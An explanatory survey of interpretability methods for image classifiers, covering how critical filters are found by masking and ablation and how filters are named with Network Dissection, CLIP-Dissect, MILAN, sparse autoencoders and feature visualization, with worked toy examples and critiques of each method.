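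Only the weights of the added layer change during training. It adjusts them to minimise the sum of three terms:

$$L_{MC} = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_k m_k - \sum_k m_k F_k w_k^c$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{CE}$ is large when the masked network gives class $c$ a low probability, so it pushes the mask to preserve the prediction. The sparsity term counts the filters left on, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise them. The last term, the logits term, rewards keeping filters that add a lot to the class score. (The paper's equations contain its minus sign twice, which would have the opposite effect, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

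For the minimum incorrect filters, the added layer produces amounts $a_k$ of zero or more. The final layer receives $F_k + a_k$, and training minimises

$$L_{MI} = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_k a_k$$

where the cross-entropy now refers to the chosen alternative class. There is no logits term. The result is a list of filters with the amount by which each would have to rise, like the red-eye activation of 1.67 that would have turned the toy blackbird into a cowbird.

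For one photograph of a red-winged blackbird, the prediction was 99.8 per cent with only 13 filters, compared with 99.9 per cent with all 512. The minimum number of filters depends on $\lambda$. When Tariq and colleagues raised it from 1 to 4, the average number for this class on test pictures fell from 21.9 to 11.4, but the cross-entropy nearly tripled, meaning the masked network gave the class a lower probability. Leaving out the logits term removed about one more filter per picture but also raised the cross-entropy.

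### What happened when the filters were off

A set of filters can be sufficient without being necessary, so Tariq and colleagues also tested the classifier without them. For each of five species, they collected the minimum correct filters from all the test pictures of that species and switched them off together. As a control, they switched off 40 random filters. With all filters on, the classifier's overall accuracy was 69.5 per cent.

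| Species | Recall, all filters on | Recall, minimum correct filters off | Recall, random filters off | Overall accuracy, minimum correct filters off | Number of minimum correct filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 67.4% | 43 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 31 |
| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 37 |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 33 |
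| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 44 |

The effect is large for every species. The random control did almost nothing for four of the five, but it made the classifier miss a quarter of the myrtle warbler pictures it had recognised, which gives an idea of how much a random choice of filters can matter. These percentages are based on very few pictures. The test set contains 30 pictures of red-winged blackbirds, and the number recognised fell from 28 to 9. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the resulting recall of 30 per cent runs from about 17 to 48 per cent.

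The researchers also chose the filters on the same 30 test pictures they used to measure the drop. This tends to exaggerate the drop, since a filter that mattered only for a peculiarity of one picture could be chosen and then counted as a success when removing it made the model get that picture wrong. They had trained the added layer on separate pictures, and a fall from 28 to 9 is too large for selection alone to explain. But the table does not show how far recall would fall on new photographs of blackbirds. They could have measured this by choosing the filters on half the pictures and testing on the other half, as Ghorbani and Zou did.

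Random filters are a weak control as well. Many of the 512 will be barely active on a blackbird, or have almost no weight for that class, so removing them would probably have little effect. A stronger control would be the 31 filters with the largest average contribution $w_k^c F_k$, which anyone can calculate directly from the original network. If removing those did as much damage, the second network would have added nothing to the ranking.

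The model depends on these filters much more for red-winged blackbirds than for the average species, but it also uses them for other species. Tariq and colleagues conclude instead that the filters represent features exclusive to the class. In their results, overall accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.6 per cent, a net loss of about 110 correct answers among the 5,794 test pictures, and only 19 of those answers were for red-winged blackbirds. Filter 147, which appears in the minimum correct set for nearly every red-winged blackbird, also appears in the set for a bronzed cowbird.

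### When a small set is sufficient for almost any picture

A side result in the same paper raises a more serious doubt. Tariq and colleagues report that with $\lambda$ at 2 and an average of 16 filters left on, the masked network predicted "red-winged blackbird" for 99.1 per cent of the pictures in the test set, though only about one in 200 shows that species. The method can therefore find a set of filters "sufficient" for a blackbird prediction even when the picture shows a sparrow or a gull.

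The toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture of a bronzed cowbird produces an activation of 3 in the red-eye filter, 2 in the plumage filter and, because of a trace of red on the wing, 0.1 in the red-patch filter. The cowbird scores 12 and the blackbird 2.2. A mask that switches off every filter except the red-patch filter lowers the cowbird's score to 0 and the blackbird's to 0.2. The network now answers "blackbird" because the mask removed the evidence for the cowbird. The same mask preserves the prediction for a picture of a real blackbird, and an auditor who looked only at that picture would take this as proof that the red patch had decided the prediction.

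The red patch may well have decided the prediction, but the prediction staying the same under the mask isn't enough to show this, because the mask can remove all the competing evidence. The ablation results are better evidence that the blackbird filters matter for recognizing blackbirds, because switching them off leaves the evidence for every other class largely in place.

It is also hard to know how much of an explanation comes from the classifier and how much from the second network. The added layer has about 262,000 weights, more than twice as many as the final layer whose decisions it explains. Training the second network from a different random start might produce different filters for the same picture, but the paper does not test this. An audit of all 200 species would need 400 of these networks, one per species for each of the two kinds of filter.

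*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second network. It sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class, $w_k^c F_k$, from largest to smallest. It then selects features in that order, adding each one's contributions to the scores of all the classes, until the predicted class is ahead. On ImageNet, half of the pictures needed no more than one feature in ResNet-50, three in a standard vision transformer, and four and seven in two other networks. One feature in the vision transformer was active in 78.1 per cent of a class's pictures but selected in 10 per cent.

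The list follows from the classifier's own weights, so two auditors will get the same one. But its features are only sufficient, meaning that they keep the prediction when all the others are set to zero. The median list for ResNet-50 had one feature, so the largest contribution was often enough by itself to put the class ahead. The network might have made the same prediction without that feature, if others would have put the same class ahead.

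### Critical paths

Other researchers have looked for sufficient sets that span several layers, which they call critical paths. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) used a VGG-16 trained on ten classes of small images. For each class, they scored each filter in the last six convolutional layers by multiplying its average activation by a measure of how strongly the class score responds to it. They kept the top tenth and deleted the rest, without retraining. The reduced networks recognised 98.6 per cent of the images in their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0 per cent of the others.

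That false positive rate means that about half of the pictures a reduced network accepted were from the wrong class. With ten equally common classes, there are 900 other pictures for every 100 of the right class, and 11 per cent of 900 is 99. The path holds most of what the network needs to recognise a cat, but the network relied heavily on the deleted filters to reject pictures of everything else.

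A path can also contain filters that played no part in the original prediction. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that search for the smallest group of neurons that preserves the network's response. Removing an active neuron changes the input to the next layer, which can activate a neuron that was silent. If that neuron helps restore the prediction, the search may keep it. To show how large this effect could be, the researchers wrote an algorithm that deliberately avoided removing silent neurons. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, about 69 per cent of the neurons it selected had been inactive when the intact VGG-16 processed the picture. For an existing method, the figure was about 8 per cent with the more favourable of two starting settings.

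An auditor who visualised those neurons would be looking at a path that the search had created. Khakzar and colleagues recommend instead selecting neurons by their contribution in the intact network, where inactive neurons score zero. Tariq and colleagues' minimum correct filters avoid this problem because no convolutional layers come after the mask.

### Filters that cover for one another

It is also hard to test whether a filter is necessary, because networks contain many filters that do similar work. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the effect of removing one unit at a time. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on particular classes fell sharply. In the fifth convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a drop of over 10 per cent on some class when removed, and the largest drop was 50 per cent. These figures are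 for the class most affected by each unit's removal, and ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so chance will have produced some of the smaller drops. Removing several units at once gave clearer results. Removing the five most important units for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 per cent, and removing 10 to 15 left it very low.

An auditor who measures only overall accuracy will therefore miss most critical filters. Selecting filters that respond mainly to one class does not work well either. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that most neurons had little effect on accuracy when removed, and that the size of the effect had little to do with how selective the neuron was. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later study that confirmed this for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when several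 units were turned off together, and attributes the difference to redundancy. Redundancy may also be greatest in the deeper layers, where audits usually start. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that removing neurons from these layers had smaller effects, and suggests that many of them are redundant.

Shapley values account for redundancy in the two-filter example, but they do so less well in a large network. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its performance, after which removing more can make little difference. Nearly all of the measured drops therefore come from networks in which at least nine tenths of the filters still work. In such a network, two particular filters are both missing at most about 1 per cent of the time, so two filters that can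 substitute for each other will get very little credit, even if the network depends heavily on having one of them. If a shortcut is spread over many filters, each may rank far below a single filter that detects something harmless.

Training can affect how heavily a model relies on a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of a face classifier while randomly switching off filters, which encourages filters to work independently. Removing the most important filters harmed this version less than the first, although removing 30 of them still destroyed its performance.

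Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, measured how poorly removing filters one at a time predicts the effect of removing many together. They removed a random 5 per cent of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50 and recorded how far the correct class was ahead of its nearest rival. After 100,000 trials, they used linear regression to give every filter a score for each picture. The sum of the scores predicts the correct class's lead when a new combination of filters is removed. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results, against 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so even the better scores are a rough guide to what a group of filters does.

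### What to put in a filter's place

Switching off a filter means replacing its output with something else, and the replacement can itself disrupt the network. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation is not the same as removal, because it pushes the network's activations into states that differ systematically from normal ones. A network trained with a filter always present has not been trained to work without it.

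Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one, or produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows that the network needed the component. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least harm on average:

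$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(M(x, a),\, M(x))\,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal output, $M(x,a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. Fixing the component at any constant removes all the information it carried about the input, so if another constant does more harm than $a^*$, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

They applied this to GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the typical component, substituting the best constant did only 33 per cent as much damage as substituting the average value, and 11 per cent as much as substituting zero. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from the choice of replacement. The proportions may be quite different for image classifiers, but the same problem could affect the results of Ghorbani and Zou, who used average values,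 and Tariq and colleagues, who used zeros.

Setting a convolutional filter to zero is less artificial than doing the same to a component of a language model, because a filter outputs zero when its pattern is absent. Switching off the red-patch filter has the same effect on the final layer as showing the network a blackbird with no red patch. This is a reasonable case to test, but it doesn't show what the network would predict if it had never learned to look for the patch. Setting 496 of 512 filters to zero is harder to justify, since no photograph of a bird is likely to produce that state.

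Averages have a drawback too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another input, deletes only the information that varies between inputs. If every X-ray in the auditor's collection has pen marks, the average output of the pen-mark filter will be high, so replacing the filter's output with that average will change almost nothing and the filter will look unimportant.

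### Looking only at the last layer

Tariq and colleagues search only the last convolutional layer, though they say the method could work on any layer. In a follow-up paper, *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2025) justify this choice by saying that the last layer's filters have the most impact and represent more abstract features, including whole objects.

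The second half of that is well supported, but the first depends on what the auditor measures. Ghorbani and Zou searched every layer of Inception-v3 and found that the filters with the most influence on overall accuracy tended to be in the early layers, where they respond to features such as white against black or vertical stripes. The filters that mattered for particular classes were more common in the later layers. A last-layer search is better suited to checking whether the classifier recognises ducks by the water behind them than to checking whether it is affected by image contrast or scanner noise. Information about contrast or noise has to pass through the last layer to affect the prediction, but by then it may be mixed into many filters that respond mainly to something else.

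### Ranking units in transformers

The same methods apply to vision transformers, with a different unit in place of the filter. The unit can be an attention head, which is one of the several attention operations that a transformer layer usually runs in parallel. Shah and colleagues used a smaller unit, a single row of a weight matrix, and scored 82,944 of these rows in a vision transformer using 200,000 random ablations.

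Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, ranked the 384 attention heads in each of four video transformers. In each of 3,000 trials, they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with averages, trained a simple classifier on the network's resulting output, and recorded how much accuracy fell. A head's importance is the average loss over the trials in which its output was replaced. In V-JEPA, one of the four, removing the most important quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on an action-recognition test by 34.3 percentage points, while removing the least important quarter raised it by 3.9.

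The group of heads whose removal did the most damage included many that did not rank highly on their own. When Yang and colleagues removed this group, the quarter of the heads that attend to the nearest parts of the picture, accuracy fell by 43.6 points. Their explanation is that these heads pass information in short steps from layer to layer, so that together they connect distant parts of the video. An auditor who inspected only the highest-ranked heads would have overlooked much of this group.

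The ranking of heads also depends on the task. In V-JEPA, 57 of the 96 heads in the top quarter for recognising actions were also in the top quarter for recognising objects, compared with 24 expected by chance. In another of the four networks, the overlap was only 34.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through each head. It then removes the highest-ranked heads step by step and compares the result with removing heads that scored near zero. Removing even a large share of the low-scoring heads reduced accuracy only slightly. This comparison is useful for checking whether the ranking separates important heads from unimportant ones, but it can reveal a group like the one in V-JEPA only if someone thinks to remove the whole group together.

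### Needing a filter and having a weakness

These rankings don't show whether a model should depend on a critical filter. A bird classifier should depend on its red-patch filter, but a filter for pen marks may be just as critical to an X-ray classifier, even though pen marks are not a sound basis for its predictions.

In the X-ray example from the previous section, the same filter could rank as important or harmful, depending on the pictures the auditor uses. Suppose that switching off one filter turned the classifier with the shortcut into the one that ignores the cue. On the original test set, accuracy would fall from 96.1 to 93 per cent, so the filter would count as important. At the second hospital, accuracy would rise from 79 to 93 per cent, so it would count as harmful.

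Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find filters that lowered accuracy for particular groups. Their network, trained on photographs of celebrities to classify faces as male or female, was right for 98 per cent of its test pictures. On a separate collection with equal numbers of Black and white women and men, its accuracy for Black women was 54.7 per cent. They calculated Shapley values from half of this collection and removed the filters with the most negative values. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9 per cent and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent, while accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. In another experiment, they ranked the filters of Inception-v3 by how much they helped an attacker who alters pictures to cause mistakes. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy.

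Shah and colleagues got a similar result on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Switching off 210 of 22,720 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 64 to 83 per cent without lowering average accuracy. For transformers, *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) searches CLIP for attention heads that degrade its image representations, and suppresses them to improve those representations.

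In the face and bird experiments, the researchers already had pictures from the groups on which the network did badly. Shah and colleagues needed only 20 pictures from each group, but someone still had to know that the background mattered and sort the pictures by it. An auditor with only the original test set would see the shortcut filters ranked near the top, among filters that detect beaks and wings, and would have to work out what each one responds to.

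## Naming what the filters respond to

A ranking gives the auditor a list of filter index numbers. The simplest way to name a filter is to run a large collection of pictures through the network, find the ones that activate the filter most, and look for what they have in common. The activation map shows which part of each picture the filter responded to. If the 15 strongest responses of filter 295 all come from red patches on black wings, "red wing patch" is the obvious name.

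In a collection of 50,000 pictures, those 15 are 0.03 per cent. The filter may also respond, less strongly, to thousands of others that nobody has looked at. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) examined a wider range of pictures for some of the filters that were easiest to name. The names fitted pictures from the top 0.1 per cent of activations quite well, but many pictures from the top 1 and 5 per cent were only slightly related to the names. Names of colours fitted better than names of objects. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a collection may contain too few pictures of an object to fill the top 1 per cent. But the filter's weaker responses also contribute to the class scores.

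The name an auditor gives a filter also depends on the image collection. If the collection contains no X-rays with pen marks, a filter that detects pen marks will respond most to whatever looks most like one, perhaps the edge of a rib, and the auditor will name the filter after that.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found that the pictures that activate a filter most are not always those in which the network uses it most. They pass the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the filters, and choose the pictures in which the filter receives the largest share. The same filter can then have different example pictures for different classes. One VGG-16 filter, which they call "animal on branch", drew on lower-layer filters for horizontal wood and for colourful feathers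 when the network recognised a bee-eater, so an auditor who named it after the bird would overlook its response to branches.

### Network Dissection

Inspecting pictures by hand is slow, and two people may see different things in them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this with a calculation in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts. Most of the labels mark individual pixels as belonging to an object, part, material or colour, while scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. The method names a filter in five steps.

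1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold. For filter $k$ and picture $x$, this gives a mask $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that carry the label of concept $c$, and repeat for every concept.
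5. Name the filter after the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, which divides the pixels in both masks by the pixels in at least one of them, added up over all the pictures:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a collection has 10 million pixels, so the filter's mask covers about 50,000. The label "bird" covers 60,000 pixels, of which 10,000 are in the mask. The union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 = 100,000 pixels, so the score is 10,000 / 100,000, or 0.10. The label "tree" covers 400,000 pixels, of which 25,000 are in the mask, so its score is 25,000 / 425,000, or about 0.06. The method names the filter "bird", although half of its mask lies on trees and only a fifth on birds.

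The formula is biased towards small concepts because the mask is always small. In this collection, a label covering more than 1.25 million pixels could not score above 0.04 even if the filter responded to nothing else. This is a drawback for an audit because backgrounds such as sky and grass cover large areas and are common shortcuts.

To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 picture regions that most activated each filter of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They counted only filters for which the raters had accepted an earlier human-written description.

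| Layer of AlexNet | Filters | Filters with an accepted human description | Share of those for which raters accepted the automatic name | Share for which a second group accepted the human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 71% | 91% |

Even in the last layer, nearly half of the 256 filters lack a name confirmed in this way. The 71 per cent applies to only 194 filters, so about 138 have confirmed names, or 54 per cent of the total.

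The method can only choose from the labels in its collection, Broden. It labeled one filter "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Broden has no label for pen marks on X-rays. To add one, an auditor would have to collect marked X-rays and outline the ink, which they would be unlikely to do unless they already suspected that the ink affected the model.

### Names from words and captions

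*CLIP-Dissect* needs no labelled pictures because it uses CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture in a collection. The method then names each filter with the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most, in practice the top 100. It named the filters in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

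A word such as "animal" fits the top pictures of many filters and so distinguishes none of them. To allow for this, the method uses a version of the following score, where $E$ is the set of strongly activating pictures and $d$ is a candidate name:

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if the name suits these pictures, and the second lowers the score of names that would suit any filter's pictures. Suppose "bird" has a probability of 0.5 for these pictures and 0.4 in general, while "red wing patch" has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01. With $\lambda$ at 1, "red wing patch" scores much higher. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, "bird" scores slightly higher. The same filter can therefore get a different name depending on $\lambda$, a setting the auditor may never have looked at.

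Each unit in a network's output layer stands for a class, so its correct name is known. Given ImageNet pictures and the 1,000 class names to choose from, *CLIP-Dissect* named 95 per cent of these units correctly. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures covering fewer subjects, it named 46 per cent. It could sometimes name a unit without any picture of the right thing. CIFAR-100 contains no birds, but *CLIP-Dissect* still identified the species for 22 of 59 bird units.

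Filters inside the network have no official names, so Oikarinen and Weng had two people compare 500 names, each with the ten pictures that most strongly activated its filter. Counting a doubtful match as half, the names fitted 65.5 per cent of the filters. The figure was about 81 per cent in the first layer and as low as 41 per cent in one middle layer. In a larger study, paid online workers rated the names' fit at an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so a middling rating is weak evidence that a name is right.

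Some errors came from confusing a pattern with the things that usually have it. The method gave the name "zebra" to a filter that was probably detecting stripes, and "underwater" to one that was probably detecting blue. People who labelled the second filter by hand made the same mistake.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit instead of choosing a word from a list. Its developers showed people the 15 image regions that most strongly activated each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, and collected three descriptions of each set. They trained a captioning model on these descriptions and used a score like the one above to choose among its suggestions. MILAN can produce names that no list of single words contains, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It also makes mistakes, such as calling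 a set of brass instruments "noodle dishes".

Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler method, FilTag, in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*. It averages each filter's activation over all pictures of a class and tags the most active filters with the class name. One VGG-16 filter received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", which suggests that it detects a black and yellow pattern. The researchers reviewed 100 filters by hand and found that 88 had tags with something in common.

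The guess depends on having many varied classes. In an X-ray classifier with two classes, every tag would be "disease" or "no disease", and a filter for pen marks would get the same tag as a filter for inflamed lung. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that class names do not identify parts such as ears or wings.

### One filter, several meanings

All of these methods assign one name to each filter, but some filters, called polysemantic, may respond to several unrelated things. MILAN's developers found one that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. A common explanation is that a network has more patterns to detect than filters, and can use the same filter for patterns that rarely appear together.

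A network with two filters and three classes shows how classes can share filters. A dog's face activates filter A at 3 and filter B at 0. A wheel activates A at 0 and B at 3. A cupcake activates both at 2. The class scores are A − B for "dog", B − A for "wheel" and 0.8 × (A + B) for "cupcake".

| Picture | A | B | Dog | Wheel | Cupcake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 0 | **3** | −3 | 2.4 |
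| Wheel | 0 | 3 | −3 | **3** | 2.4 |
| Cupcake | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **3.2** |
| Dog beside a wheel | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **4.8** |

The network recognises dogs, wheels and cupcakes correctly with only two filters, so training does not push it to give each object its own filter. But when a dog sits beside a wheel, the network labels them a cupcake. An auditor who had named the filters "dog face" and "wheel" after the pictures that activate them most strongly would not have predicted this error.

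Filters line up with concepts better than chance would produce. Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer in a way that preserved all the information and that the next layer could undo. The number of different concepts matched by at least one output fell by 80 per cent. Studying individual filters is therefore reasonable, although some will respond to more than one concept.

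Some features also contribute to predictions for many classes. Geng and colleagues, whose *VisionLogic* selects the features with the largest contributions, found one in ConvNeXt that helped explain predictions for 534 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An auditor who named this feature from pictures of one class would be guessing about the other 533. The feature could still have a single meaning, since a fur detector would be useful for many animals.

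### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders, which the first section introduced, are an attempt to undo this sharing. If $x$ is the list of a layer's activations, the version described there computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $z$ lists the feature strengths, with all but the strongest set to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training sets the weight matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$. $z$ is usually much longer than $x$, so there can be more features than filters.

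For the dog and cupcake network, the autoencoder could learn three features: "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B equally". If only one feature can be active at a time, a dog picture activates "A alone" and a cupcake picture activates "A and B equally", so each feature has one meaning. The dog beside the wheel still activates the cupcake feature, which fairly describes the network's mistake. Concept activation vectors also describe combinations of units, but they start from a concept the auditor chose.

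*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides the most detailed evidence on vision transformers. Its researchers annotated 6,600 features by hand across all layers of three models. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. The features were hardest to interpret in the middle layers, where they responded to things such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. The features also reproduced more of the model's output than neurons did when linked into circuits, which researchers can use to look for shortcuts.

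The features do not capture everything in a layer's activations. The researchers accepted an autoencoder if it reproduced more than 85 per cent of the variation in them, and a shortcut could lie in the part that is missing. A person who finds a feature easy to name may also be wrong about it. The blind comparison measured how clear the features looked, but not whether their names predict what they will respond to.

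Other results are encouraging but have the same difficulty. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in image encoders, image generators and models that combine pictures with text, and used features to steer a generator's output. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changed the training of autoencoders on a ResNet-18 to favour features with a single meaning, which raised the share of each feature's top pictures that came from the same class. By that measure, however, a feature that detects water behind ducks, boats and swimmers would score poorly, although it has one meaning and is what an auditor wants to find.

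Another way to measure whether a feature has one meaning is to use a separate image model to score how similar the feature's top pictures are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) finds that such models differ in how similar they rate pictures in general, so the result may depend on the choice of model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* notes that few tests use complex pictures where the right answer is known. One existing dataset contains realistic bird pictures with a single attribute swapped, but its makers designed it for another type of model.

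### Testing a name on generated pictures

If a filter detects red wing patches, it should respond to new pictures of red wing patches. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an automatic test of a filter's proposed name. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the name. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the test compares the filter's average activations on the two sets. The main score, AUC, is the probability that the filter responds more to a random generated picture than to a random control picture. A score of 0.5 means the name does no better than chance.

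They first tried the method on output units, whose names are known. Correct names scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random names 0.44 to 0.49. They then scored three naming methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. One of these, INVERT, chooses the label whose pictures a unit best separates from other pictures. This gives it an advantage because it optimises an AUC itself.

| Network and training pictures | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
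|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's poor results are partly due to the image generator, because MILAN often produced descriptions that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". All the methods did worse in early layers.

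LINE (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to find names as well as test them. A language model proposes a name, an image generator draws it, and the language model uses the filter's response to check whether the name was an improvement. For one filter, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". LINE's names averaged 0.95 on the CoSy test, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE used the same image generator as the test. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

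A name can score highly even when it describes only part of what a filter responds to. Suppose a filter in an X-ray classifier responds equally to pen strokes and to tubes, and 2 per cent of the control X-rays show tubes. A generated X-ray with a pen stroke will activate the filter more strongly than the other 98 per cent of controls and tie with the 2 per cent, so the name "pen stroke" scores 0.99. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether common measures detect when a name covers too little or too much. Many failed, including AUC and tests that use only strongly activating pictures, and the paper concludes that auditors should not rely on them alone.

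Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole range of activations. They used an image-text model to score how well each photograph in a dataset fits the filter's name, and correlated the scores with the filter's activation. LINE had the highest average correlation, about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for the other two. We shouldn't expect a value near 1, because most photographs have nothing to do with any given name and the image-text model makes mistakes. Still, a correlation of 0.05 accounts for well under 1 per cent of the variation in activation, even though the same names scored 0.95 on the generated pictures.

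These tests also need a generator that can draw the concept, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that one may not exist for medical or satellite images. Geng and colleagues do without a generator by blurring part of a real picture and checking whether the feature falls below its threshold. This shows which region the feature depends on in that picture, but a person still has to decide what about the region matters.

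### Pictures made from the filter

Feature visualization starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a filter's activation. The resulting image often shows repeated eyes, feathers or wheels, and it does not depend on which photographs the auditor has.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes feature visualizations as it processes photographs. They made visualizations for the output units of Inception-V1, where the correct class is known, and compared the activations that these and photographs caused in earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, activations from a class's visualization were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose in the last third. The test covered one network and one visualization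 method, though the method is widely used.

The researchers also showed that a developer could deceive an auditor. They added a few units to Inception-V1 that detect whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress and switch the response accordingly. This let them make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They used another technique to make the visualizations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without affecting accuracy.

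Even an accurate visualization shows only the input that a filter responds to most. Two filters can share that input and respond differently to others. One might respond to anything yellow and the other only to yellow beside black, yet both could respond most to the same yellow and black pattern. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activation does not guarantee being able to predict whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Visualizations may still be informative about many filters, but the researchers recommend using them to form ideas about a filter, not to confirm those ideas, and always alongside real pictures.

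### What a bad name does to an audit

If a filter is given the wrong name, an auditor can find a real weakness but wrongly predict where else the model will fail. Suppose a fish classifier depends on the filter that *CLIP-Dissect* called "underwater". The auditor suspects that the classifier is using the habitat and tests it on photographs of fish on a grey deck. It fails, which seems to confirm the suspicion. But if the filter responds to blue, the classifier will also fail on fish in brown river water, and may do well on a fish lying on a blue tarpaulin.

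Partial names are harder to catch because they pass the tests. If the auditor calls the shared filter "dog face", pictures of dogs will activate it, and switching it off will make the model worse at recognizing dogs. Only a picture of a cupcake would reveal that the filter also responds to cupcakes, and the name gives the auditor no reason to try one.

Most predictions also depend on several filters. Tariq and colleagues needed 13 to preserve the prediction for one red-winged blackbird. In the last block of the two networks that Oikarinen and Weng examined, names fitted about 70 per cent of filters. At that rate, about four of the 13 would have a poor name. An auditor can reduce the risk of relying on a poor name by looking at pictures that activate the filter moderately as well as those that activate it most, and by asking which other names would fit them.

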